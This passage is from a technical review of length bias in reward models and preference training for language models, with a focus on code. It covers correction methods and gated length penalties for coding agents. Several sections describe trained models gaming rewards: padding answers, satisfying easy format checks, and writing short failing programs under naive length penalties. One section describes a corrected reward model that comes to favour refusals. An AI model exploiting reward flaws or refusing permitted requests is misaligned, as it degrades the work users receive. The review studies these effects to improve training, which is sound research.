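Most of the improvement in automated scores did not require the extra length. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, the older reward model raised the score from 62.4 to 80.7 and the length by 18%. The English reward model raised the score to 87.0 and the length by 238%. On the coding tasks in WildBench, a collection of requests from real users, the score rose from 51.7 to 57.6 with the older reward model and to 62.0 with the English one. Language models do the scoring, so some of the English reward model's advantage could come from a bias toward longer answers in those models.

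Wang and colleagues report scores for coding prompts but not the length of the answers. Their formatting counts exclude code blocks, but they show that at least the prose became more elaborate. With the English reward model, the average WildBench answer went from 11 list items to 29 and from 0.6 headings to almost 10.

In one printed example, two policies wrote a folk tune in ABC notation, which represents music as text. The policy trained on the English reward model wrote a 14-bar tune and added an introduction to the notation, an explanation of its choices, software recommendations and advice on composing. The policy trained on the multilingual reward model wrote a 16-bar tune with a short explanation. All the extra length was in the material around the tune. If coding answers followed the same pattern, the programs would hardly change. But programs might grow too, because they have no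 conventional length as tunes do, and a model can always add another helper function.

Wang and colleagues defend the long answers, arguing that users can easily skip what they don't need and that beginners may find it useful. This is a fair argument for explanations but a weaker one for code, which someone has to maintain.

The code subset had the widest length gap, and a reward model trained on it alone scored 94.0% on Easy and 52.2% on Hard. Nobody in the study trained a policy on that reward model. Doing so and measuring only the programs would test much more directly whether programmers' choices lead to verbose code.

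### Longer answers without longer reasoning

Models that reason before answering can add extra tokens to their reasoning as well as their answers. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately while training Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. On mathematics and science problems, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. On general requests, such as writing and conversation, a reward model gave each answer a score from −5 to 5.

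On the general requests, the eight-billion-parameter model's answers grew rapidly in characters, while its reasoning hardly changed in length. The researchers attribute this to reward models' tendency to favour longer responses. GRPO's division by answer length can't be the cause, because their version of the algorithm gave every token in a group equal weight. It also had no KL penalty, so nothing in the reward kept answers near their original length. Some of the growth may have been useful, since a base model has to learn what a complete answer looks like.

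Zeng and colleagues then added two length penalties for the general requests. One applied when the answer was more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning, and the other when the answer exceeded 1,024 tokens. With both penalties, reasoning and answers grew together, and answers stayed shorter than without the penalties. The first penalty partly explains the longer reasoning, because a model can avoid it by reasoning for longer as well as by answering more briefly.

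The penalties alone did not control length. When the researchers trained the model only on general requests, with the penalties still in place, its reasoning and answers both grew sharply after about 50 steps, and the researchers stopped the run at around 150. Including problems with checkable answers evidently helped limit the growth. The second penalty also stopped increasing at 4,096 tokens, so a model lost nothing more by continuing past that point.

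The experiment separates reasoning length from response length, but it provides no direct evidence about code length. The researchers left programming out of the training because running tests would have made the system more complicated. Still, the result suggests that a biased reward model could lengthen a coding model's visible answer, which contains the program, without changing the reasoning.

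### Automatic rewards for code

A reward can affect the length of code even if no person or learned reward model is involved. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion models to write code. Diffusion models start with a sequence of blanks and fill them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The training used combinations of five automatic rewards, which checked whether a program could be extracted from the output, whether its syntax was valid, how well it scored on an automatic code checker, how closely it resembled a reference solution, and how many tests it passed.

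After training on hard problems, some combinations made the output longer on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, without producing more correct programs. Their averages reached up to 179.8 tokens. After training on easy problems, the most accurate model on LiveCodeBench, a harder set, averaged 121.7 tokens, while models trained with other rewards averaged up to 190.1. Ouyang and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if three separate attempts all passed.

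The effect of mixing rewards on accuracy differed between the two models. On LiveCodeBench, DiffuCoder solved 14.9% of the problems after training on test results alone and 8.4% to 10.8% after training on mixtures. Dream-Coder solved 3.6% with test results alone and 11.1% with all five rewards. For both models, the total reward rose during training mainly because they quickly learned to satisfy the simplest checks, while the reward for passing tests stayed low. When a model already earns nearly all the points for format and syntax but still rarely passes a test, the remaining rewards have more influence on the code it writes, including its length.

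Pylint, the code checker in this study, could itself reward length. Its default score is ten minus ten times the number of problems per statement, with errors counting five times as much as style warnings. A program with one style warning scores 8.75 if it has eight statements, but 9.67 if it has 30. Adding unnecessary statements that trigger no warnings therefore raises the score of any program that isn't already perfect. By default, Pylint also deducts points for functions without a description at the top. If the researchers kept these defaults, their reward favoured longer code and more documentation, although Pylint would also penalise some padding, such as unused variables.

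These lengths are closer to code length than those in the other experiments, because the models' main task was to write a program. But they cover everything the model generated, which may include text outside the program, and a 256-token limit cut off the longest outputs. They also come from models trained on different rewards, rather than from one model before and after training. None of these five experiments reports the number of program lines before and after preference training from the same starting model, so we can't assume that the growth they found in whole answers also applies to code.

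## Reward models and training objectives corrected for length

If a reward model's preference for length makes language models write longer answers, removing it should make them shorter, and it usually does. In four sets of experiments, language models trained on corrected rewards wrote answers 15% to 54% shorter than models trained on the original rewards, and automated judges rated the shorter answers higher. Almost all of this evidence comes from general requests. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) gives separate results for code, and a correction that greatly changed the chat scores had almost no effect on the code results.

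### Subtracting the usual score for each length

The simplest correction deducts a fixed amount from the reward for every character or token. The amount is hard to choose because reward models score on different scales. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) deducted 0.001 points per character, a common setting. Most reward models then ranked language models more accurately, but one became less accurate and another barely changed.

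Huang and colleagues instead estimate the deduction from the reward model's own scores. They assume that a score is the sum of the answer's quality and a bias that depends only on length. They also assume that, over a large and varied set of answers, quality has no overall relation to length. The average score at each length then shows the bias, and they subtract it:

corrected score = score − average score of answers of about the same length

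Suppose that the reward model scores the class version of `word_counts` 0.1 above the short one, as before, and that it has also scored thousands of other answers:

| Version | Length in tokens | Score | Average score at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short function | 60 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Class version | 240 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.15 |

The class version scores 0.10 higher than the short function, but answers of its length usually score 0.15 higher than answers as short as the function. Correcting for length therefore puts the short function ahead by 0.05. If β is 0.05 and the model starts out equally likely to write either version, it would write the class version 27% of the time after training with the correction, compared with 88% without it.

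Few answers have exactly 240 tokens, so the researchers estimate the average score at that length by locally weighted regression. The method uses a fixed share of the answers, those closest in length to 240 tokens, and gives each a weight of (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is the answer's distance from 240 tokens and D is the distance of the farthest answer included. If D is 100, an answer of 250 tokens has a weight of almost 1, one of 290 tokens has 0.67 and one of 330 tokens has 0.02. The method fits a straight line to the weighted scores, then repeats the fit a few times, giving less weight to answers whose scores are far from the line. The final line's value at 240 tokens is the estimated average. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on a single processor.

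On RewardBench, a test set of answer pairs, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02 across 33 reward models, and their average accuracy rose by about three points. Part of that gain comes from the test. The shorter answer is correct in 60% of RewardBench's pairs and in 90% of its hardest chat pairs, so any correction that favours shorter answers will improve accuracy somewhat. In fact, the researchers got the best results by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bias, which is more than is needed to make the scores neutral.

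The method also fits one curve to answers from all prompts, which could create a preference for verbose code. For example, a reward model with no length bias might score every answer to a hard problem 0.5 lower than answers to easy ones. If easy problems get 60-token programs and hard ones get 240-token programs, the average score will be 0.5 lower at 240 tokens. Subtracting that average would raise the class version by 0.5 relative to the short function. *One Bias After Another* makes the more general point that removing a correlation across all prompts need not remove it among answers to one prompt. A developer could reduce the problem by subtracting each problem's average score and average length before fitting the curve. This would not take much data, since Huang and colleagues found that a few hundred answers were enough for a useful correction.

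### Separating length from quality inside the model

Other corrections change the reward model itself. Shen and colleagues (2023) used a product of experts, training two models together so that one would capture the length bias and the other would learn quality. ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a single model with two outputs, one trained to track length and the other to track quality. Only the quality output serves as the reward.

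ODIN measures the link between length and reward with an ordinary correlation coefficient, which captures only straight-line relationships. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the relationship is not a straight line. They trained a small network, called the fitting model, to predict a reward model's score from the length of the answer alone. Scores rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, sometimes falling slightly. With a fixed penalty per token, the total penalty would keep growing after the bias had levelled off, so long answers would be penalised too heavily.

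The researchers then continued training the reward model on human preferences with an extra term in its loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + |correlation of r with the fitting model's prediction|

The extra term penalises the reward model when its scores follow the pattern predicted from length alone. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so that the fitting model can be updated as the bias changes.

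Before the correction, a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people on 80.7% of pairs in which they preferred the longer answer and 56.9% of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Afterwards, it agreed on 73.6% and 65.7%. The gap, the crude measure of length bias described earlier, fell from 24 percentage points to eight, while overall accuracy dropped only from 70.1% to 69.8%. For a reward model based on Gemma, the gap fell from 33 points to three, and overall accuracy rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy on longer answers to the model no longer using length as a shortcut. The correction may also have made the model worse at recognizing longer answers that people preferred for good reasons.

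Cai and colleagues (ICLR 2026) take almost the opposite approach and train the reward model to take length into account. They first tested how much ordinary reward models use the prompt, by replacing each prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with an unrelated prompt. The six reward models still scored the originally chosen answer higher 56% to 65% of the time, about as often as with the real prompt, and made the same choice in at least 85% of pairs.

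Their remedy adds pairs made of one answer and two prompts. Suppose that a rater chose the 30-line class version over the eight-line function. One added pair teaches the reward model that the class version is a better answer to the plain request than to the same request with "in ten lines or less" attached, because it breaks the limit. Another teaches it that the short function is a better answer to the request with the limit, which it meets, than to the plain request. (The researchers used limits on words, not lines.) The loss for these pairs is

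−log sigmoid(r(request, chosen) − r(request + broken limit, chosen)) − λ log sigmoid(r(request + met limit, rejected) − r(request, rejected))

where λ sets the balance between the two kinds of pair. Each comparison uses the same answer twice, so the reward model can succeed only by reading what the prompt says about length. Both kinds of pair are necessary. With only one kind, the reward model learned that any limit in the prompt was bad, or that any limit was good, and its accuracy fell back to about that of an ordinary reward model.

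To test whether reward models can judge quality separately from length, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, making the worse answer longer in one version and shorter in the other. Ordinary reward models chose the better answer 54% to 61% of the time, ODIN's 56% to 68%, and those trained with Cai and colleagues' method 70% to 73%. The method roughly doubles the number of training pairs.

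### Pairs that vary one thing at a time

Another option is to write new preference pairs in which length cannot explain the choice. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, started from 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer was preferred. For each pair, GPT-4o-mini wrote about nine variants that kept the content but changed the length, for example by adding filler or removing repetition. It also wrote about as many that kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing detail or substituting different information.

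A reference reward model then compared the answers again. If it preferred a long answer A to a shorter answer B, but usually changed its choice when the lengths changed, the researchers counted the original choice as biased. They found this bias in 47% of pairs. For each biased pair, they added training pairs in which B is preferred to a version of A cut to B's length, and others in which an answer is preferred to an equally long version with worse content. The final set had about 412,000 pairs.

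The reference reward model chose the preferred answers in these new pairs, because the researchers had discarded the original preference labels. If it chose an answer for a bad reason once the lengths matched, the model trained on that pair learns the same mistake. The resulting reward models were also weak. On Chatbot Arena pairs where people preferred a clearly shorter answer, one reward model agreed with them 25% of the time before the correction and 49% after. The bias fell sharply, but the model was still no better than guessing. Its average on RewardBench was also close to 50% both before and after. The correction mainly removed a misleading signal, without teaching the model to recognise better answers.

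### Answers written by the trained models

All four teams trained language models on their corrected rewards and had automated judges compare the answers with those of a reference model on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. The table gives one example from each:

| Correction | Change in length | Win rate with the original reward | Win rate with the corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local regression (Huang and colleagues) | −22% | 41.8% | 51.4% |
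| Bias fitting (Zhao and colleagues) | −31% | 58.6% | 62.2% |
| One answer, two prompts (Cai and colleagues) | −54% | 40.3% | 49.3% |
| Content and length varied separately (Kim and colleagues) | −45% | 19.0% | 37.2% |

The rows are not comparable because each team used its own models and reference answers. All the win rates except those of Cai and colleagues are adjusted for length, which tends to help a model that writes less. But the unadjusted win rates also rose from 61.7% to 67.3% for Zhao and colleagues and from 28.5% to 32.6% for Kim and colleagues. The judges therefore preferred the shorter answers even without the adjustment.

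Huang and colleagues also tested their models on eight standard benchmarks that don't depend on a judge's taste. Ordinary DPO lowered one Gemma model's average from 63.7 to 55.3, and correcting the rewards for length reduced such losses. The uncorrected rewards apparently harmed the models in ways other than making them wordy.

There is still reason for caution about the size of these effects. Zhao, Cai and Kim and their colleagues all tested ODIN for comparison, and their results disagree:

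| Test of ODIN | Change in length | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | −4% | +0.4 |
| Cai and colleagues | −44% | +4.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | −50% | −6.8 |

Each team applied ODIN to its own models and data, and had more reason to tune its own method than to tune ODIN. The new methods' results might vary as much if other researchers applied them to other models and data.

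None of the four teams reports code separately from other requests in its main results, so it is unclear whether the shorter answers lost explanations, lines of code or both.

### A correction that worked on chat and not on code

Wang, Donoway and Murfet, of the company Resolution, kept the existing preference pairs and changed how much each one counts. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs, then estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's errors on *RM-Bench*. They call this estimate the pair's susceptibility. In *RM-Bench*, the right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, and the wrong answer does in Hard ones.

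Retraining the model once per pair would be far too slow. The researchers instead sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model and looked at how their errors varied together:

susceptibility = −covariance(loss on the benchmark, loss on the pair − average loss on all pairs)

If the copies that do unusually well on a certain pair also tend to do well on the Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. From these estimates the researchers calculated a weight for every pair that would lower the loss on Hard and raise it on Easy. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained the reward model again. The table shows its accuracy before and after, averaged over five runs:

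| Kind of task | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 29.9% → 65.9% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 90.5% → 65.5% |
| Mathematics | 21.4% → 35.2% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 88.7% → 77.3% |
| Code | 29.1% → 29.4% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 73.0% → 73.2% |

The correction eliminated the gap between Easy and Hard on chat. On code, the gap stayed at 44 points, and none of the three changes was larger than its margin of error. The reward model therefore still preferred elaborate answers on code, though it no longer did on chat.

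One possible reason is that the correction works mainly through length. The weights depended more on length than on any other surface feature the researchers measured, and among pairs of about equal length, they had almost no relation to lists or headings. The styles in *RM-Bench* also differ much less in length for code than for chat. If this reward model favours comments and formatting in code answers more than length, the correction would not change that preference. Another possible reason is that few of the training pairs affect how the model scores code.

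Wang, Donoway and Murfet also tried a version with a separate target for each kind of task, the largest being for code. Averaged over all tasks, it raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7. But accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer edition of RewardBench, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version. This drop matters because they used *RM-Bench* both to define the correction and to measure its success.

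### Changing the training objective

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so researchers have changed its objective instead. Park, Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF goal and add a charge of α for every token, so that an answer y of |y| tokens earns r(y) − α|y|. The derivation from the second section then gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) − α|y|)/β)

Solving this for r and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives length-regularised DPO:

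loss = −log sigmoid(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) + α(|chosen| − |rejected|))

Training changes the model less when the chosen answer is longer, because the α term already accounts for part of the preference, and more when the chosen answer is shorter. With α at 0.001, the class version of `word_counts` is penalized 0.18 more than the short function, so its reward goes from 0.1 higher than the short function's to 0.08 lower. At β = 0.05, its share of the trained model's answers falls from 88% to 17%.

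Cai and colleagues compared length-regularised DPO with ordinary DPO on four models. Length regularisation raised win rates by six to seven points on two Qwen models, by three on a Llama base model and by almost nothing on the instruction-tuned Llama. It made answers 10% to 13% shorter for the two instruction-tuned models but 7% to 13% longer for the two base models. A length penalty evidently doesn't guarantee shorter answers when the model is still far from the optimum the formula describes. A DPO version of Cai and colleagues' own method shortened answers for all four models, by 13% to 60%, and raised win rates by 12 to 22 points.

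SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, replaces DPO's sum over tokens with an average and does without the starting model:

loss = −log sigmoid((β/|chosen|) log π(chosen) − (β/|rejected|) log π(rejected) − m)

Here m is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. Raising every token's probability by 1% now adds as much to a short answer's score as to a long one's, so a longer chosen answer no longer makes the gap easier to widen. Meng, Xia and Chen report that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 without making answers much longer.

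SimPO averages a response's log probability over its tokens, which corrects for length in the training objective but doesn't change the preference data. If raters usually chose code with many comments, a model trained with SimPO would still learn to write comments.

### When an answer deserves its length

All these methods risk removing length that people want. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons and sometimes ask for them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails for some groups of prompts, such as requests for concise answers, and let developers adjust the strength of the correction.

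Wang, Donoway and Murfet's correction had a side effect of this kind. *RM-Bench* includes requests that a model should answer instead of refusing. When the style favoured the full answer, the original reward model scored it above the refusal 96% of the time, but the corrected one did so only 52% of the time. Full answers are usually much longer than refusals, and the new weights had trained the reward model to penalise longer answers. The researchers traced most of the side effect to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this in a further experiment.

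Some reward models in general use may have the same fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) tested reward models on three answers to each of many school mathematics questions: a correct one, a wrong one and a padded version of the correct one, averaging 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. An older model did no better than chance at telling the unpadded correct answer from the wrong one, but much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did worse when it was padded, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to prevent a preference for long answers.

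The researchers repaired both kinds of error with the same method. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over padded correct answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction p that represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from the activations h for every answer:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

The gap narrowed whether the model had favoured wordiness or penalised it, and accuracy on the concise answers did not suffer.

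A reward model can reasonably score a padded correct answer below a concise correct one, but letting concision outweigh correctness is a mistake. The mistake would be serious for code, because a reward model that penalised verbosity as these do could score a short program with a bug above a long program that works.

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) observed that earlier methods often overcorrect for length and lead to worse results. They add a component that analyses each prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly, so a request for a thorough explanation need not get the same correction as a simple factual question.

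### Necessary lines and padding in the same program

Adjusting for the type of request is not enough for code, because one program can contain both necessary lines and padding. The class version of `word_counts` contains a possibly useful type check and redundant comments, and its total length does not distinguish between them.

If the extra line that makes `word_counts` ignore punctuation has 40 characters, a penalty of 0.001 per character lowers the reward for writing it by 0.04 points. At β = 0.05, that cuts the odds of the trained model writing the line by more than half, unless the reward model raises the score for what the line does. Many reward models could not be relied on to do this. The Gemma model in Wang, Donoway and Murfet's experiment chose the right program only 52% of the time when the styles matched. Correcting such a model for length would discourage both useful and useless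 lines.

Code has an advantage over prose because developers can run tests. Kim and colleagues had to use a trained classifier, which could only estimate whether two answers had the same content. Developers could take a program that passes its tests, add an unused class or a redundant check, confirm that it still passes, and train the reward model to score the longer version no higher. They could also delete a necessary line, confirm that the program now fails, and train the reward model to prefer the longer, working version. Fitting Huang and colleagues' curve only to programs that pass would keep the correction from rewarding short programs that don't work.

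These methods depend on how thorough the tests are. If the tests for `word_counts` used only text without punctuation, these methods would classify the line that strips punctuation as padding. Error handling is especially likely to be misclassified this way, since it changes nothing when the input is normal. For error handling to count toward the reward, the tests have to include missing files, empty lists and values of the wrong type.

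Comments are harder to judge, because no test can show whether a comment helps its reader. It may be better to let the user decide, as Cai and colleagues' method would allow. A reward model trained on pairs of requests, with and without an instruction such as "no comments" or "in ten lines or less", could favour short code only when users ask for it.

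## Training for shorter code and its effect on correctness

Developers who want shorter programs can include length in the reward, but a simple length penalty can train a model to write short programs that fail their tests. Suppose a program earns one point for passing its tests and loses 0.001 points per token. A correct program of 1,100 tokens earns 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, while a wrong one of 10 tokens earns −0.01, so training on this reward would favour the wrong program.

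Shorter programs have the same problem, because an attempt may fail. If passing earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.001, a 600-token attempt that passes with probability p earns p − 0.6 on average. Stopping after ten tokens earns −0.01, so the attempt earns more on average only if its chance of passing is above 59%. On harder problems, the model would get more reward by writing almost nothing.

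Reducing the length penalty doesn't always weaken its effect. When every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards differ only by the length penalty, and GRPO divides those differences by their standard deviation. Two failed attempts of 100 and 1,000 tokens get advantages of +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 0.001 or 0.0001 per token, so the model learns to produce shorter failed attempts in both cases.

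### Penalising length only when the program works

A gated penalty avoids this by applying only to successful attempts. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, used one to train a small coding agent, a model that reads and edits the files of a software project through tools. A failed attempt earns 0. A successful attempt of n tokens earns

1, if n ≤ N

1 − α ln(n/N), if n > N

where N is a free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. With illustrative values of 500 for N and 0.1 for α, the two kinds of penalty compare as follows:

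| Attempt | Plain penalty | Gated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 10 tokens | −0.01 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,100 tokens | −1.10 | 0 |
| Right, 400 tokens | 0.60 | 1 |
| Right, 1,100 tokens | −0.10 | 0.92 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | −4.00 | 0.77 |

Each doubling of length beyond the allowance lowers the score by 0.07 points. At this strength, a correct answer would score below a failure only once it exceeded about 22,000 times the allowance. With α at 0.5, that would happen at 7.4 times the allowance, so developers have to choose α with their longest outputs in mind.

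The gate also needs care in algorithms that scale rewards within a group, as GRPO and FrogNano's algorithm do. If all eight attempts at a problem pass, but four earn 1 and four earn 0.92 because they are longer, the longer ones get an advantage of −1 after scaling, as if they had failed. If instead four attempts fail, two earn 1 and two earn 0.92, the advantages are −1.00, +1.08 and +0.92 respectively, so length makes only a small difference. The FrogNano team discards groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, so length is never the only cause of reward differences within a group.

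A gated penalty on the program alone could have a strong effect. Under the formula for the optimum of reward training, each doubling of length divides a correct program's odds by 2^(α/β). The class version of `word_counts` is four times as long as the short function. With an allowance of 60 tokens, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the class version's share of the trained model's answers would fall from 50% to 6%.

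### Training on the shortest correct program

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this on programs, although it changed the training data instead of adding a penalty. The researchers used 4,500 problems from APPS, a collection of exercises from programming sites. They added 30 solutions per problem from three language models to the human solutions in the collection, then discarded every program that failed a test. For each problem, they paired the shortest remaining program with the longest, counted in tokens, and marked the shortest as chosen. This produced 3,349 pairs.

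The researchers trained six models with one to seven billion parameters in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce the short programs and ignores the long ones. DPO uses both programs in each pair. The third method applies SFT first and DPO afterwards. Each model then wrote five programs for each of 500 new problems. The table shows how many of the correct programs were shorter than the solution supplied with APPS:

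| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 20.0% | 96.7% | 42.1% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 51.3% | 86.8% | 51.8% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 36.5% | 92.1% | 43.3% | 93.0% |
| Magicoder, 6.7B | 65.7% | 93.4% | 61.1% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 66.7% | 91.5% | 64.6% | 93.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

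SFT accounts for most of the change. DPO alone had little effect on five of the models and made two of them slightly less concise. The exception was Llama, which wrote so few correct programs that its percentages mean little.

Yin and colleagues use a small example to show how DPO can make a preferred program less likely. A model writes three programs with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, and the training data contains one pair, in which the first program is preferred to the second. DPO's loss reaches zero once the second program's probability is zero, even if the first has fallen to 20% and the third has risen to 80%. If the first program was preferred because it was shorter, and the third is long, the training has made the model more verbose.

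These results show that training data can change the length of programs as well as the prose around them. They give weaker support to the idea that preferences cause verbose code, because training models to imitate short programs changed program length far more than training them on comparisons between short and long ones. The preference pairs also came from programmers and other models. Preference training on a model's own programs, which is closer to how RLHF works, might have a stronger effect.

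The percentages don't show how much shorter the code became. A program one token shorter than the APPS solution counts the same as one that is half as long, and the researchers give no average lengths. They separately compared programs for only the problems that all four versions of a model had solved, and the version trained with SFT and then DPO most often wrote the best program. This suggests that its programs were probably not shorter just because it solved easier problems.

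### What happened to correctness

Yin and colleagues don't report how many problems the models trained for conciseness solved, but their other figures imply that the largest Qwen model solved between 91 and 101 of the 500 problems (18.2% to 20.2%) after SFT and DPO. It solved 91 with at least one program that was shorter than the APPS solution. With five attempts per problem, it wrote at most 455 such programs. These made up 97.7% of its correct programs, so at most ten correct programs were not shorter, and they could have solved at most ten more problems.

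The same calculation gives a range for the other models. The last column shows models trained by the same method on pairs chosen for correctness instead of length:

| Model | Solved before training | Solved after training for conciseness | Solved after training for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1.4% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 8.6% | 6.4–7.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 9.4% | 8.6–11.8% | 14.6% |
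| Magicoder, 6.7B | 16.0% | 18.6–23.4% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 17.8% | 16.4–22.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 20.8% | 18.2–20.2% | 25.8% |

After training for conciseness, two models solved more problems than before, two solved slightly fewer, and the direction of change for the other two was unclear. The results show no sign of a collapse in correctness, and differences of one or two percentage points on 500 problems could easily be due to chance.

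The comparison with training for correctness is less favourable. Three of the six models certainly solved fewer problems when trained for conciseness, and the gap is at least 5.6 points for the largest Qwen model. The shortest solution to a competition problem may be a dense program that a small model can't imitate reliably. The two sets of pairs also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of brevity.

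Yin and colleagues state that people prefer concise code because it is easier to read, but they didn't have people choose the short programs, so their experiment doesn't test this. Token count is a rough measure of readability, and when experts compared commented and uncommented programs for Mokhova and colleagues, they disagreed widely.

### A reward for stopping after one line

Unneeded code is easier to penalise when developers know how long the answer should be. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, trained models to write the next line of a file in a larger project. The models often kept writing after that line. Because the reward applies to the whole output, credit for a correct first line would also reinforce the unwanted lines after it.

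To discourage this, the researchers added a small reward for length:

reward = (1 + identifier match) × text similarity + 0.2 × format + 0.1 × length

The length term is 1 if the model writes exactly one line and 0 otherwise. Text similarity compares the output with the real next line, and identifier match compares the names of variables, functions and classes. A perfect answer earns 2.3 points, of which only 0.1 is for length.

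The other reward terms already penalize extra lines. Suppose the model writes a correct 40-character line, then adds 40 characters containing as many wrong names as the first line had right ones. If similarity is 1 minus the share of characters to change, it falls from 1 to 0.5, and the identifier match falls from 1 to 0.67. The combined term drops by 0.83, from 2 to 1.17, which is more than ten times the drop in the length reward.

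The researchers tested their method by removing parts of it. Before training, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder reproduced the exact next line in 20.0% of Python cases and 26.8% of Java cases. Training with the full method raised these figures to 35.9% and 42.5%. Training without the group of rewards that includes the length reward gave 34.3% and 40.8%.

Dai and colleagues did not remove the length reward by itself, so its share of the 1.6-point difference is unknown. They also don't report how often the trained models wrote more than one line. Their scoring rewards an exact match with the original code, so it would mark a different but equally good line as wrong.

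This reward needs no gate because the model can't earn more by writing less than a line, although even a wrong line earns the 0.1 points. A developer can't use the same rule for whole programs, because nobody knows the right length in advance. The length of a reference solution could serve as a target, but the model would copy any verbosity in the reference.

### Shorter reasoning and shorter agent runs

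Most length penalties for coding models don't target code. In FrogNano's reward, n counts everything the agent writes, including its reasoning, messages and tool calls. The final patch, the set of changes to the project's files, may be a small part of that total.

FrogNano has four billion parameters, and its developers at Microsoft trained it in five rounds on about 1,500 artificial tasks in real software projects. Its reasoning grew longer with each round, which made training slow, so they introduced the gated penalty in the third. They tested every version on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which come from real bug reports:

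| Version | Tasks solved | Tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | 11,000 |
| Round 1 | 48.2% | 12,000 |
| Round 2 | 53.4% | 16,300 |
| Round 3, with the penalty | 58.3% | 13,200 |
| Round 4 | 58.6% | 14,700 |
| Round 5 | 61.6% | 19,300 |

In the third round, output fell by 19% while the success rate rose by almost five points. The researchers also generated new training tasks for each round, so they can't attribute all of the change to the penalty. They compared training with and without the penalty and report that it limited the growth in output without noticeably harming performance, but they give no figures. Output rose again later even though the penalty remained. By the fifth round, the limits on the agent's turns and on the amount of text it could use had both doubled.

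The tool calls suggest that the penalty did not make the patches smaller. In the third round, the average number of calls per task fell from 52.2 to 38.6. Calls to the command line fell from about 43 to 26, but calls to the editing tool rose from about six to about seven. An agent can also edit files from the command line, and the researchers don't report the size of the patches. Still, most of the reduction seems to have come from running fewer commands.

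Kim and colleagues also tried picking the shortest of several attempts at a task, and found that this agent's short attempts were about as reliable as its long ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the shortest attempt was right 60.4% of the time, compared with 61.5% for an attempt picked at random. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, the figures were 38.0% and 37.6%.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, found that a penalty can go too far even with a gate. They trained a model to judge whether a program for a competition problem is correct and, if it judges the program wrong, to produce an input that makes the program fail. Without a length control, the model's median output grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens in 50 training steps, and the share of aborted attempts, nearly all of which ran out of time, doubled to 27%.

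Their penalty subtracts 0.6 points from an attempt that earns at least 0.9 points and is longer than three quarters of the top-scoring attempts in its group, but only if at least a quarter of the group shares the top score. A rare success on a hard problem therefore keeps its full reward. A penalised success still earns at least 0.3 points, more than the 0.2 available for calling a wrong program wrong without finding an input that breaks it.

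With the penalty on at every step, the results changed as follows:

| Median output in tokens | Wrong programs broken | Median number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| 17,200 | 62.3% | 10 |
| 12,900 | 59.1% | 7 |

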